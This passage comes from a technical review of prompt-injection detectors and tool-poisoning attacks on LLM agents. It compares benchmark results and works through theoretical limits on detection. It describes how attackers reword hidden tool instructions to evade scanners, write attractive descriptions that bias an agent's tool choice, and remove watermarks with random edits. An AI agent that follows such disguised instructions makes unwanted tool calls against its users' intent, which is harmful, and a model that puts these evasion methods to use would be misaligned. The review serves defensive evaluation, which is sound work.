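CAD's result in the banking suite suggests that context can reveal some of these disguised injections, perhaps because the altered bills still differed from the bills in its training data. However, CAD can't separate an instruction from useful information in the same sentence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it has to remove or keep the whole sentence.

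Some defences check where the important details of an action came from instead of judging the text. ROPE, developed by a team that overlaps with AutoDojo's, blocks a payment if the recipient's account came from untrusted content rather than the user. In Ma and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against ROPE, and the agent completed 59.6% of its tasks, compared with 66.7% without a defence. Rewording has little effect on such a rule because it doesn't change where the account number came from. The rule can still fail if its policy is too permissive, and it can block legitimate actions if the policy is too strict.

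### The cost in completed tasks

A detector that removes harmless sentences can leave the agent without information it needs. The false positive rate doesn't show how much this matters, because losing one sentence may have little effect or make a task impossible. Benchmarks therefore measure how many tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking it.

On AgentDojo, PIGuard cut this share from 65.8% to 44.5%, and ProtectAI cut it to 47.4%. On AgentDyn, the agent completed none of its tasks with ProtectAI, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 13.2% of the time.

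CAD lowered the score by about 8 percentage points on AgentDojo and 10 on AgentDyn. The AgentDojo figure is imprecise because retraining the detector with different random starting values changed the result. The average over four training runs was 57.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of almost 8 points on either side.

Whether a detector is worth using also depends on how easily the agent follows injections without it. The table shows Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo results for five agents, with and without PIGuard.

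| Agent | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, PIGuard | Adaptive attack success, no defence | Adaptive attack success, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 43.9% | 52.4% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 33.3% | 34.7% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 89.5% | 45.6% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 47.4% | 8.7% | 5.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 47.4% | 1.8% | 0.8% |

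PIGuard reduced adaptive attack success by 30 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the agent lost nearly half of its completed tasks. That loss might be justified if each attack could do serious harm. For Claude Haiku 4.5, PIGuard prevented successful attacks in 1% of cases, while the agent lost about a third of its completed tasks. A static test would make PIGuard look better, because no static attack succeeded against any of the five agents when they used the detector.

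The low rates for the newer models don't prove that they resist injections in general, because AutoDojo ran for only six rounds and people or longer searches might find injections that work. But the rates do show that GPT-4o-mini, the agent in CAD's main results, is unusually vulnerable. Liu and colleagues argue that such agents still matter because many businesses will choose cheap models.

### Training on paraphrases

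Developers can try to prepare a detector for rewording by including reworded injections in its training data. Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash paraphrase the malicious sentences in CAD's training set. For each injection and document, they requested three rewrites in each of seven styles, with instructions to preserve the attacker's goal. They placed the rewrites in the original documents, computed the embeddings again and trained the classifier further:

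training loss = α × loss on documents with paraphrased injections + (1 − α) × loss on original documents

The loss measures the classifier's errors, and α sets how much the paraphrased material counts. A higher α should make the detector more likely to flag unfamiliar wording and to remove harmless sentences. The table gives the results with GPT-4o-mini. The first row shows CAD without this extra training, and the other rows are averages over three training runs.

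| α | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: adaptive attack success | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| 0.001 | 58.8% | 8.1% | 27.8% | 10.4% |
| 0.005 | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

CAD already kept attack success below 10% on both AgentDojo and AgentDyn without this training, although Liu and colleagues emphasise that the training can keep it below that level. The benefit of the training is a further reduction. On AgentDojo, attack success fell from 8.0% to 6.6% with almost no loss of completed tasks, or to 3.8% with a loss of 7 percentage points. On AgentDyn, it fell from 8.6% to 6.5% with a loss of more than 10 points.

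They also call the drawback of reaching zero on AgentDojo modest, although it reduced completed tasks by more than a quarter. The effect varied widely between suites. With α at 0.05, the agent completed as many banking tasks as before, but its completion rate fell from 67% to 57% in the Slack suite and from 50% to 12% in the travel suite. A setting that works for banking could therefore make an agent nearly useless for travel tasks. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing α separately for each application.

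On AgentDyn, it's unclear how much of the drop in completed tasks comes from the paraphrases. Completed tasks fell by 9 points even with α set to 0.001, which gives the paraphrases almost no weight. The detector in the first row had no extra training, so the additional training itself may have caused the drop. A fair control would be that detector trained for equally long on the original data alone.

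The 36.7% starting point may also be too high. When Liu and colleagues raised CAD's threshold from 0.5 to 0.75, the average completion rate on AgentDyn fell to 23.3%. A higher threshold should make CAD remove fewer sentences, which shouldn't make the agent less useful, so some of the variation must come from something other than the threshold.

Liu and colleagues also tried a method that needs no paraphrases. They shifted the embedding of each malicious training sentence slightly in the direction that most increased the classifier's error, then trained the classifier to recognise the shifted embedding. The shifted embedding may not match any real sentence, but the trade-off was nearly the same as with paraphrases. Training on paraphrases usually preserved slightly more completed tasks. The similar results suggest that developers may be able to use established training methods from image recognition,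 where attackers can make small continuous changes.

Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that training on prepared paraphrases may not stop a more determined attacker. They tested StruQ and Meta SecAlign, two defences that train the agent's own model on examples of injections. Their attacks succeeded every time against StruQ and 96% of the time against Meta SecAlign, where the reported success rate for static attacks was 2%. They argue that training on a fixed set of attacks doesn't generalise, and that robustness requires generating new attacks against the model during training.

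DeepSeek wrote CAD's paraphrases in advance, without feedback from the detector. Training on them still helped against AutoDojo, even though the detector had not been trained on AutoDojo's attacks. But AutoDojo's search is short, and the much longer searches in Nasr and colleagues' study were far more successful against the detectors that both teams tested. Against Protect AI's classifier, AutoDojo's success rate was 16% on AgentDojo, compared with more than 90% for Nasr and colleagues' attacks, though the agents and the feedback also differed. CAD's low attack success rates, with or without the extra training, are therefore evidence about attackers who stop after a few rounds.

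## Rewriting poisoned tool descriptions

CAD, a detector that protects a running agent, can compare each sentence with the user's request. A scanner reads a tool's description before any user has made a request, so it has to judge from the metadata alone whether the text belongs in the description.

Several papers report that rewritten tool descriptions evade most scanners almost every time. They describe two different attacks:

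- Disguised instructions. The description tells the agent to do something the user didn't ask for, and the attacker rewords it until the scanner passes it. The harm is in the text.
- Attractive descriptions. The description gives the agent no such instruction. It makes the tool look better than an honest competitor so that the agent chooses it, and the harm is in the tool's code.

Researchers have used the term "implicit" tool poisoning for two different attacks, which makes the results easy to confuse. In *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the poisoned tool's description contains an instruction, but the agent never calls that tool. *TRUSTDESC* uses the term for descriptions that contain no instruction.

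### Disguised instructions

Li and colleagues' system, MCP-ITP, rewrites hidden instructions automatically. The attacker publishes a tool whose description directs the agent to use another tool, on a legitimate server, that can take consequential actions such as changing files. Because the legitimate tool carries out the action, monitoring the poisoned tool's behavior would not reveal the attack.

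The system uses three models:

- DeepSeek-V3 acts as the attacker and writes five new versions of the instruction in each round.
- Qwen3-8B acts as the detector and gives each version a verdict and a reason.
- Qwen3-32B stands in for the agent. It receives practice requests that would normally lead it to an ordinary tool, and the program records which tool it calls.

A version earns one point for each request on which the stand-in calls the attacker's target, and half a point if the stand-in calls the poisoned tool itself. If the detector flags the version, the version loses half as many points as there are requests. With five requests, a flagged version that gets the target called every time scores 2.5, and an unflagged version that does so three times scores 3. The paper's text gives this rule, but its pseudocode repeats the deduction for every request, so a flagged version could never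 beat an unflagged one.

The best version goes into the next round, along with the detector's reason and the requests on which that version failed. The search runs for three rounds by default but stops early if a version scores close to the maximum. This is detector-in-the-loop rewriting with a surrogate detector, because the search doesn't query the scanners used in the final test.

The test cases come from *MCPTox*, a benchmark of instructions hidden in tool metadata. It covers 353 tools on 45 real servers, and 548 of its 1,497 cases involve a poisoned tool that the agent doesn't have to call. Li and colleagues compared their rewritten descriptions with the benchmark's hand-written ones on nine models, running three of them with reasoning both on and off, for a total of 12 agent settings. The table shows attack success rates for eight of them.

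| Agent | Hand-written | Rewritten by MCP-ITP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.2% | 84.2% |
| o1-mini | 59.5% | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.8% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 45.1% | 69.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 32.5% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 9.5% | 28.8% |

Rewriting raised attack success in all 12 settings, and by more than 10 percentage points in eight of them. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small gains for DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini may be due to chance. The success rates measure how often the agent called the target tool, whether or not the call did any damage. In one of the paper's examples, the agent opened an email that the user had asked it to delete.

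The evidence is mixed for Li and colleagues' claim that more capable models are more vulnerable. Turning on reasoning raised attack success against Qwen3-32B from 28.8% to 69.9%, but the largest Qwen3 model was harder to manipulate than Qwen3-32B, whether reasoning was on or off. All the agents predate 2026, so the rates may be different for current models.

When Li and colleagues replaced Qwen3-32B with the more capable o1-mini as the stand-in agent, the finished descriptions worked less well on most of the agents. They explain that o1-mini followed the early versions too readily, so the search stopped before it had found wording that worked on other models. An attacker may therefore do better to tune a text on a stand-in that is hard to manipulate.

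### How many disguised instructions the scanners caught

Li and colleagues tested the finished descriptions with two detection methods, Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard and one they call "Oracle", which they never define. Oracle probably comes from *Automatic Red Teaming LLM-based Agents with Model Context Protocol Tools* (2025), which presents another system for generating malicious tools, because it is the only source they cite for their detection methods besides the one for AI-Infra-Guard.

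In the results labelled o1-mini, AI-Infra-Guard flagged 17.2% of the hand-written descriptions but only 1.0% of the rewritten ones, while Oracle flagged 77.4% of the hand-written descriptions and 31.4% of the rewritten ones. In the results labelled Qwen3-14B, AI-Infra-Guard flagged 0.3% of the rewritten descriptions and Oracle flagged 22.0%. Qwen3-14B isn't among the agents in the study, so the labels probably refer to the model that ran the detector, not the agent under attack.

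The 1.0% figure is weak evidence of rewriting's effect, because AI-Infra-Guard already missed 83% of the hand-written descriptions. Oracle's results are more informative. Rewriting raised the evasion rate against Oracle from 23% to 69%, but Oracle still caught nearly a third of the rewritten descriptions.

By a rough calculation that assumes flagged descriptions work as often as unflagged ones, about 13% of the hand-written descriptions would both pass Oracle and direct o1-mini to the target tool, compared with about 57% of the rewritten ones. Rewriting improved both evasion and attack success here, but the two conflicted when Ma and colleagues gave their rewriting model PIGuard's scores.

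Li and colleagues acknowledge that the detection rate rises when a scanner uses a stronger model. In their results, both detectors flagged more of the rewritten descriptions with o1-mini than with Qwen3-14B. A stronger model can help because the description, however it is worded, must still tell the agent to use another tool, and a closer reading is more likely to catch that instruction.

A scanner that understands descriptions better may still fail to separate poisoned ones from honest ones, because honest descriptions also refer to other tools. Such references caused false alarms in Shaikh and Montaruli's pattern scanner. A scanner could treat references to another server's tools as more suspicious than references within the same server, which would fit MCP-ITP's attack, but some honest tools depend on other servers. Li and colleagues report no false positive rates, so Oracle's higher detection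 rate may come partly from flagging more descriptions overall, including honest ones.

It's also unclear how much the detector's feedback contributed. The study varies the stand-in agent and the number of rounds, but doesn't test a search without the detector. Some of the drop in detection could come from replacing blunt hand-written commands with a language model's smoother prose.

### Attractive descriptions

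*Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) presents TSA, a system that writes attractive tool descriptions. An attacker publishes a tool that does the same job as an honest one but also contains harmful code. Agents generally see only the message a tool returns, so they can't tell what else it did. Dai and colleagues tested only the descriptions and built no harmful tools.

TSA searches for a description as follows:

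- Qwen3-8B writes ten candidates based on the honest tool's description. Eight include an explicit cue to select the tool, and two don't.
- A surrogate agent, Llama-3.3-70B, receives a user's request and a set of tools that includes both the honest tool and the attacker's. The program records whether it chooses the attacker's tool, the honest one, an unrelated one or none.
- The program computes each candidate's perplexity under GPT-2 as a measure of how natural it is.
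- Qwen3-8B revises the candidates using examples of earlier successes and failures. It makes larger changes while nothing has worked and smaller ones once something has.

TSA stops searching after candidates have succeeded several steps in a row and keeps the successful description with the lowest perplexity. Its feedback comes from an agent's choices, not a scanner, so it isn't detector-in-the-loop rewriting.

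Dai and colleagues tested the descriptions on MetaTool, an existing benchmark, and on TSABench, which they built from real MCP servers. With ten tools available, the surrogate chose the attacker's tool about 88% of the time on both. The descriptions also worked on four agents not used in the search, averaging 82% across the two benchmarks, with a high of 92.13% for GPT-5 on TSABench.

An agent with no preference between two equally suitable tools would choose the attacker's about half the time, so 82% is an increase of roughly 32 percentage points. A simplified version of TSA, which rephrased the honest description without using feedback, achieved 40%. That version also used a single request and a fixed set of tools, so feedback doesn't explain the whole gap. There is stronger evidence of manipulation from another test, in which the agent chose the attacker's tool 76% of the time even though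 three honest tools could also do the job. An agent with no preference would have chosen it 25% of the time.

### Comparing TSA with ToolHijacker

Dai and colleagues compared TSA with four other attacks. ToolHijacker combines a description of the tool's function with a command to choose it, and improves the command using a surrogate agent's responses. *Attractive Metadata Attack*, or AMA, refines a tool's metadata according to how often agents select the tool. GAPMA rewrites descriptions in the style of advertising. The simplest adds a fixed tag that marks the honest description as important.

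They ran five detectors on the descriptions. Four were built for MCP tools: MCP-Scanner, MCP-Shield, Xing and colleagues' MCP-Guard, and a prompted language model from the GAPMA project. The fifth, LLM Detector, is a language-model judge they adapted from a defence against prompt injection. The table gives selection rates averaged over the four unseen agents and both benchmarks, detection rates on TSABench, and the average rank from human readers, where 1 is the most suspicious and 6 the least.

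| Description | Agent chose the attacker's tool | Flagged by LLM Detector | Most flagged by any other detector | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | 47.6% | 90.1% | 100% | 2.57 |
| ToolHijacker | 67.7% | 85.3% | 8.5% | 2.68 |
| AMA | 64.7% | 0% | 2.1% | 3.81 |
| GAPMA | 39.3% | 0.1% | 0% | 3.90 |
| TSA | 81.9% | 0% | 4.25% | 4.00 |
| Honest original | – | – | – | 4.03 |

No detector flagged more than 4.25% of TSA's descriptions on TSABench. On MetaTool, MCP-Guard flagged 6.36%. These percentages are consistent with two and three descriptions out of 47. TSA was no better at passing the detectors than AMA or GAPMA, but agents chose its tools more often.

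LLM Detector, a simple judge, flagged 85.3% of ToolHijacker's descriptions on TSABench and 78.7% on MetaTool. The specialised scanners mostly missed the commands in these descriptions. MCP-Shield flagged none, even though it used Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge, and the GAPMA project's judge flagged only 8.5%. So using a language model isn't enough, and its instructions about what to look for seem to matter a great deal. ToolHijacker's success against the specialised scanners also doesn't show that its commands were well disguised, since a simple judge caught most of them.

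TSA's detection results are open to doubt. Dai and colleagues state that the search in their main experiments stopped after three successful steps in a row. But when they varied this number, LLM Detector flagged 54% of the descriptions at a setting of three, compared with 0% in the main results. The attack worked best at seven. The two results are compatible if the main experiments actually used a longer search, but otherwise the 0% figure is hard to explain.

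The 54% figure also suggests that the two attacks aren't sharply distinct. Most of TSA's starting candidates contain an explicit cue to select the tool, and a short search may leave some of it. A longer search appears to remove the parts that LLM Detector classifies as instructions while keeping the description attractive.

Twenty participants ranked sets that each contained a tool's honest description and the five attackers' versions, with five people ranking each of the 20 sets. TSA's average of 4.00 was almost the same as the honest descriptions' 4.03, and only ToolHijacker and the fixed tag ranked as significantly more suspicious than the honest descriptions. A study this small could miss a modest difference, but it suggests that asking users to read a description before they approve a tool would help against open commands but not much against TSA.

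### Why passing TSA's descriptions isn't a misreading

A scanner that passes one of ToolHijacker's descriptions has missed a command in the text. TSA's finished descriptions consist mostly of explanation and praise of the tool, so passing one can be correct if the scanner's task is to find instructions that try to hijack an agent.

Dai and colleagues count the description as malicious because an attacker publishes it with harmful code, but an honest developer could publish the same words with harmless code. The label depends on something outside the text, as with AI-written essays, so the two cases can't be told apart by reading the description. TSA's low detection rates therefore don't show that language models are bad at recognising reworded instructions.

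A marketplace could forbid promotional language and use a scanner to enforce the rule. The scanner would then have something in the text to detect, but that would be advertising, and many of the developers it flagged would be honest. An attacker could also switch to a plainer description that still appeals to agents. *TRUSTDESC* points out that detailed claims and examples can attract an agent as well as superlatives can.

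Prompt-injection detectors can also flag benign text. Dai and colleagues found that PromptLocate flagged every benign tool description they tested. They attribute this to the descriptions naturally containing language that resembles instructions, since they tell an agent what a tool is for. They left PromptLocate out of their comparison but gave no false positive rates for the five detectors they kept, so the low detection rates could come from detectors that assess descriptions accurately or from ones that rarely flag anything without an obvious marker.

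### Neutral rewriting by the defender

A defender can rewrite all tool descriptions in a neutral style before the agent chooses a tool, without deciding which ones are malicious. This should remove much of the advantage an attractive description has. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this defence against their own attack.

In Sneh and colleagues' scenario, the attacker is a tool provider who wants more business than its competitors. A language model proposes a new name and description for the attacker's tool. The agent then handles 100 requests with five suitable tools available, and the model receives feedback on how often the agent chose the attacker's tool. The process repeats for ten rounds, and the attacker keeps the best version. They tested ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and checking email addresses.

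As a defence, the agent's own model rewrote every tool description in objective language. The table gives the average share of requests for which the agent chose the attacker's tool. The last column gives the results after the attacker ran the search again with the defence in place.

| Agent | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, neutral rewriting | Attack adapted to the rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
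| DeepSeek Chat | 20.1% | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 18.9% | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.8% | 48.6% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 33.9% | 27.2% | 34.4% |

Neutral rewriting reduced the attack's effect on every agent but didn't eliminate it for any. Once the attacker adapted, the defence made no difference for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. For the other agents, the attacker regained between a third and two-thirds of the lost effect. Part of this recovery may be luck, because the adapted figures come from the best of several rounds, while the unadapted figures come from a fresh test of a description the attacker had already chosen.

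The defence worked much better against a static attack that added the same promotional text to every description. With Grok 3 Mini as the agent, the defence cut that attack's selection rate from 89.4% to 22.7%, close to the 20% expected by chance. Without the defence, the static attack had beaten ToolTweak's descriptions on five of the six agents.

ToolTweak's descriptions probably survive rewriting for two reasons. First, the defence changes the tools' descriptions but not their names, which Sneh and colleagues found strongly influence selection. In one test, two tools that were identical except for a number in their names had very different selection rates. Second, the search encourages factual claims that favour the tool, and a faithful rewriter would keep these even if they were false. Replacing names with neutral labels would deal with the first problem, but the second requires checking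 the claims.

Sneh and colleagues treat an equal split between tools as the ideal. This makes sense if the tools are equally good, but if one is better, neutral rewriting could hide its advantage. A faithful rewrite would also preserve a disguised instruction like MCP-ITP's, unless the rewriter recognised it and left it out. The defence would then depend on detection again.

Dai and colleagues also tried to filter descriptions by perplexity. The attacker's descriptions had slightly lower perplexity than the originals on average, but the two ranges overlapped almost completely, so a filter for unusually predictable text would reject many honest descriptions. They treat low perplexity as a sign that TSA's descriptions are hard to detect. The result supports this insofar as it shows that a perplexity filter is unlikely to work.

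The attacker's descriptions were also much longer than the originals, and length and perplexity together separated the two groups fairly well. But humans wrote the originals in this test, so a classifier trained on the difference might only learn to recognise AI-written text. Honest developers also use language models to write descriptions, and attackers can use the paraphrasing methods that already evade detectors of AI writing.

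### Generating the description from the code

A more thorough defence discards the developer's description and generates a new one from the tool's code. The system in *TRUSTDESC* does this in three stages:

- It traces which code the tool can reach when an agent calls it, and uses a language model to remove parts that never run.
- A language model describes what remains. Before this step, the system deletes comments, shortens names in the code to 20 characters and removes promotional words from them.
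- An agent tries out the claims in the description by running tasks, and the system drops claims that turn out to be false.

The last stage catches mistakes as well as manipulation. In one case, the language model wrote that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. When the agent tried this, the tool returned an error, and the system corrected the description.

The system's developers tested it on 52 tools from 12 MCP servers. An agent completed 175 of 208 tasks with the original descriptions and an average of 182.5 with the generated ones, a gain of 3.6 percentage points. Half of the tasks were based on the generated descriptions, which may have favoured them, but replacing the originals at least did not lower the overall completion rate. With Gemini 3 Flash, generating a description took 26 seconds and cost about one cent.

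The generated descriptions also contained none of the instructions or biased terms from seven published attacks, five of which used explicit instructions and two only favourable language. The developers checked this by reading the descriptions, and didn't measure whether the attacks still changed an agent's behaviour.

Disguised instructions like MCP-ITP's should disappear too, because the system never uses the original description. The attacker would have to influence the new description through the code. To test this, the developers had a language model rename functions and variables so that the generated description would make the tool more attractive. The agent could choose between the renamed tool and an otherwise identical original, so picking the renamed tool 50% of the time would indicate no effect.

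Over 15 rounds, the agent chose the renamed tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, with no upward trend. The developers conclude that the defence is robust, but an attacker could keep the version that scored 67.4%. Each round seems to have used only about 48 tasks, though, so chance probably explains some of that result. Retesting that version on new tasks would show how much of its advantage was real.

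Even with accurate descriptions, the agent may choose the less safe tool. When the developers offered it a tool alongside a copy with the security checks removed, the agent chose the weakened copy 41.6% of the time, compared with 18.8% for copies missing one feature. The generated descriptions evidently conveyed missing features better than missing safeguards.

### When the code itself is harmful

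TRUSTDESC's developers assume that a tool's code isn't malicious. They leave harmful code to antivirus programs and code scanners, which they say can identify it effectively before installation. TSA's attack depends on harmful code, so TRUSTDESC could remove the description's unfair advantage but wouldn't stop the tool from doing damage if the agent chose it anyway.

*MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether code scanners can fill this gap. The researchers had language models write tools with 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, such as stealing credentials or deleting files. A program checked that each tool worked as intended and differed enough from the earlier ones. Each successful tool cost one to four cents on average with the commercial models they tested.

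They produced 1,300 purely malicious tools, added harmful code to 5,727 real ones, and set aside 4,846 unaltered tools to measure false alarms. They then tested VirusTotal, two general code analysers and three scanners designed for agents' tools, including those from Cisco and Tencent. The scanners missed many malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones.

The tools in this study came from MCP marketplaces, so the results may not apply to scanners of agent skills. The evidence on skills isn't reassuring either, because the scanners in *After the Party* often disagreed with each other.

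In principle, an accurate description generated from a tool's code could expose some harmful behaviour, such as copying private files to an outside server. TRUSTDESC doesn't test this, and an attacker would try to hide the behaviour from the model that reads the code. The approach also needs access to the code, which users often don't have. TRUSTDESC first sampled 20 servers but had to exclude eight because they ran remotely or required a paid account. When a tool runs on the attacker's server, the user can't check its code or know whether the attacker has changed it since publishing the description.

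## What the impossibility results prove

Rewriting has defeated most of the detectors described so far, at least in some tests. Either those detectors were poorly built or no detector can work, and several papers offer mathematical proofs that none can. Most of these proofs are about AI-written text or chatbot prompts, and they apply to tool descriptions only if their assumptions hold there too.

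### A ceiling on AUROC

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit on how well any detector can separate two kinds of text, such as human and AI writing. The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds, which is the largest difference, across all possible sets of texts, in how often each kind falls into the set. TV is 0 if the two kinds are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap.

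The texts that a detector flags are one such set, so the gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate can't exceed TV:

share of unwanted texts caught ≤ false positive rate + TV

Averaging this over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, and never letting the share exceed 1, gives the bound:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If TV is 0.2, for example, the ceiling is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. The limit is stricter for a detector that must keep false alarms rare.

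| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most a detector can catch at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The best detector may not reach the upper bound, but its AUROC is always at least 1/2 + TV/2, or 0.60 when TV is 0.2. Any difference between the two kinds of text therefore makes better-than-chance detection possible.

The mathematics holds for any two kinds of text. The weak point is the premise that AI text gets closer to human text as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to establish, because nobody can measure the total variation distance (TV) over all possible texts. They offer two small experiments as evidence. In the first, larger neural networks imitated an artificial language of three-token sequences more closely. In the second, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared the sequences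 of groups in GPT-2's output with those in human web text. TV fell as the GPT-2 models got larger. But grouping tokens can only hide differences, so the measured TV is a lower bound, and the true TV may not have fallen.

The bound can also be used in reverse, to work out from a detector's results how far apart two kinds of text must be. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed at most 0.7% of the unaltered AI text and raised no false alarms, which puts TV at about 0.99 for texts like those. Paraphrased text can be far from human text too. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.055 on the output of Ranganath and Ramesh's trained paraphraser. Reversing its scores would give 0.945, which is possible only if TV is at least 0.67. The paraphrases evaded Binoculars while still differing greatly from human writing, so the failure came from a flaw in the detector that the bound didn't make inevitable.

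A detector can also escape the bound by using information from outside the text, as Krishna and colleagues' search of stored outputs does.

### The distance between honest and poisoned descriptions

For a scanner, the relevant distance is between honest and malicious tool descriptions. An attacker can try to reduce this distance by choosing ordinary wording, but the payload limits how much they can reduce it.

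Attractive descriptions like TSA's can carry their payload and still resemble benign descriptions. The total variation distance (TV) between the two could approach zero, and a scanner that read only descriptions could then do little better than guess.

A disguised instruction must still make the agent do something. Suppose 70% of an attacker's descriptions cause an agent to make a particular unwanted call, and 2% of honest descriptions do so by accident. The descriptions with this effect form a set, so TV is at least 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector that recognised the effect would catch 70% of the attacker's descriptions, however they were worded, with a false positive rate of 2%. The attacker could narrow the gap only by making the descriptions less effective or by choosing an effect that honest descriptions also commonly cause.

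Recognising the effect is the difficult part. A scanner could run an agent on the description, but it would need a similar agent, realistic user requests and a way to tell an unwanted tool call from a useful one. Still, the AUROC bound is no reason to think scanners must miss disguised instructions.

### Several samples from one source

A coin that lands heads 55% of the time is hard to tell from a fair one after a single toss but easy after a few thousand. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, make the same point about Sadasivan and colleagues' bound. If a Twitter account has posted hundreds of messages, a detector can judge them together, and TV between the two kinds of collection rises towards 1:

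TV for n samples ≈ 1 − exp(−n × I)

Here I is the Chernoff information, a measure of how much the two kinds of text differ. It is above zero unless they are identical. Chakraborty and colleagues also give a formula for how the required number of samples grows:

n ∝ (1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))

TV in this formula is the distance for a single sample, so halving it quadruples the number of samples. For a TV of 0.1 and a target AUROC of 0.95, the right-hand side is about 300. This is only a rough scale because the formula leaves out a constant factor. An active social media account might supply that many posts, but a student hands in only one essay.

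In one experiment, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 on single passages to 0.97 on pairs from the same source. This gain is suspiciously large, because if the scores were normally distributed, averaging two independent ones would raise AUROC only to about 0.81. The classifier may have learned more from the paired data, or the same passages may have appeared in both training and test pairs.

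The AUROC of existing detectors on news articles and Wikipedia passages also rose from around 0.5 to 0.9 as the text got longer. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 15%, but detection still improved with length.

The basic proof assumes that samples are independent and come from the same source. Chakraborty and colleagues extend it to related samples, such as sentences on one topic, and find that detection then needs more of them. Neither version fits a poisoned tool description well, because an attacker can put the payload in one sentence and copy the rest from a legitimate tool. Reading more sentences then adds no evidence about the payload.

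A server's other tools have the same limitation. The real servers in the MCPTox benchmark offer about eight tools each, but an attacker needs to poison only one. Comparing descriptions from many publishers in a registry might reveal that one language model had written them, but that wouldn't show they were malicious, because honest developers use language models too.

Running an agent repeatedly is a better way to get more evidence from one description, because the runs provide independent evidence of the description's effect and its sentences don't. If a poisoned description triggers an unwanted call in 30% of runs, ten runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one such call (1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>). Repeated runs help only if the test requests include the kind that triggers the attack.

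### Removing a watermark with random edits

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove that an attacker can remove any watermark without lowering the quality of the text, given two abilities. The attacker must be able to judge how well a text answers the original prompt, and to make small random changes that preserve this quality reasonably often. The attack is simple:

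- The attacker replaces a short stretch of the watermarked text at random.
- If the new version is at least as good as the original, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and tries another change.
- The attacker repeats this until the text no longer depends on its starting point.

The watermark depends on a secret random key, but the changes and the quality check don't. After enough steps, the text no longer depends on the key either, so the detector flags it only at its false positive rate. If that rate is 10%, the basic theorem guarantees that the attack will succeed about 45% of the time, because it covers only starting texts of at least median quality. A stronger assumption about the random changes raises this to nearly 90%.

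The attack preserves a text's quality but not its meaning. Zhang and colleagues point out that a student doesn't need a paraphrase of a watermarked essay, because a different essay that earns the same grade is enough.

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on news stories that Llama-2-7B had continued for 200 tokens. A smaller model, T5, proposed the changes, and a model trained on human preferences judged quality, with GPT-3.5 as a further check. Average detection scores for three watermarks fell from 3.5–8.2 standard deviations above the mean for unwatermarked text to 0.7–1.6. GPT-4 slightly preferred the original texts to the altered ones. The highest final average, 1.63, was just below 1.645, the threshold for a 5% false positive rate, so many individual texts probably remained detectable. Zhang and colleagues expect longer runs of the attack to lower the scores further.

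The quality check was essential. When T5 wrote 40 continuations by itself, GPT-4 strongly preferred the watermarked text every time.

The theorem doesn't cover ordinary detectors, because its proof depends on the random key. A scanner with a fixed rule can keep flagging the text however long the attack runs. For example, if the scanner flags every description that redirects an agent, and the attacker keeps only versions that do so, no number of random changes will produce a version that passes.

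Real scanners aren't that good, so an attacker could still try the method against them. The attacker would have to replace the quality check with a surrogate agent, run it on each new version, and keep the version if the agent still carried out the attacker's goal. MCP-ITP's search is similar, but its language model writes whole new versions instead of making random changes.

This check takes much more computation than grading an essay. An agent may follow a description on one request and not on the next, so each version needs several runs. Suppose the attacker wants 100 successful changes, one proposal in five preserves the effect, and each check takes 16 runs. The attack would then need 8,000 runs of the agent, and the result might not work on a different agent.

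The effective wordings of an instruction may also be harder to explore. Zhang and colleagues' proof requires that a series of small changes can turn any good text into any other without producing a bad one along the way. This is plausible for essays, because most would get the same grade with a phrase added or removed. But changing one phrase may stop an instruction from working, so there may be no way to get from one effective wording to another through small changes that all keep it working.

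Zhang and colleagues address this kind of objection for watermarks by noting that a prompt with a single correct answer leaves an attacker nothing to vary, but also leaves the model no room for a watermark. This reasoning doesn't apply to prompt-injection scanners, because if only a few wordings can hijack an agent, random changes are less useful to the attacker and the scanner has fewer wordings to recognise.

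### Undecidability and requests in pieces

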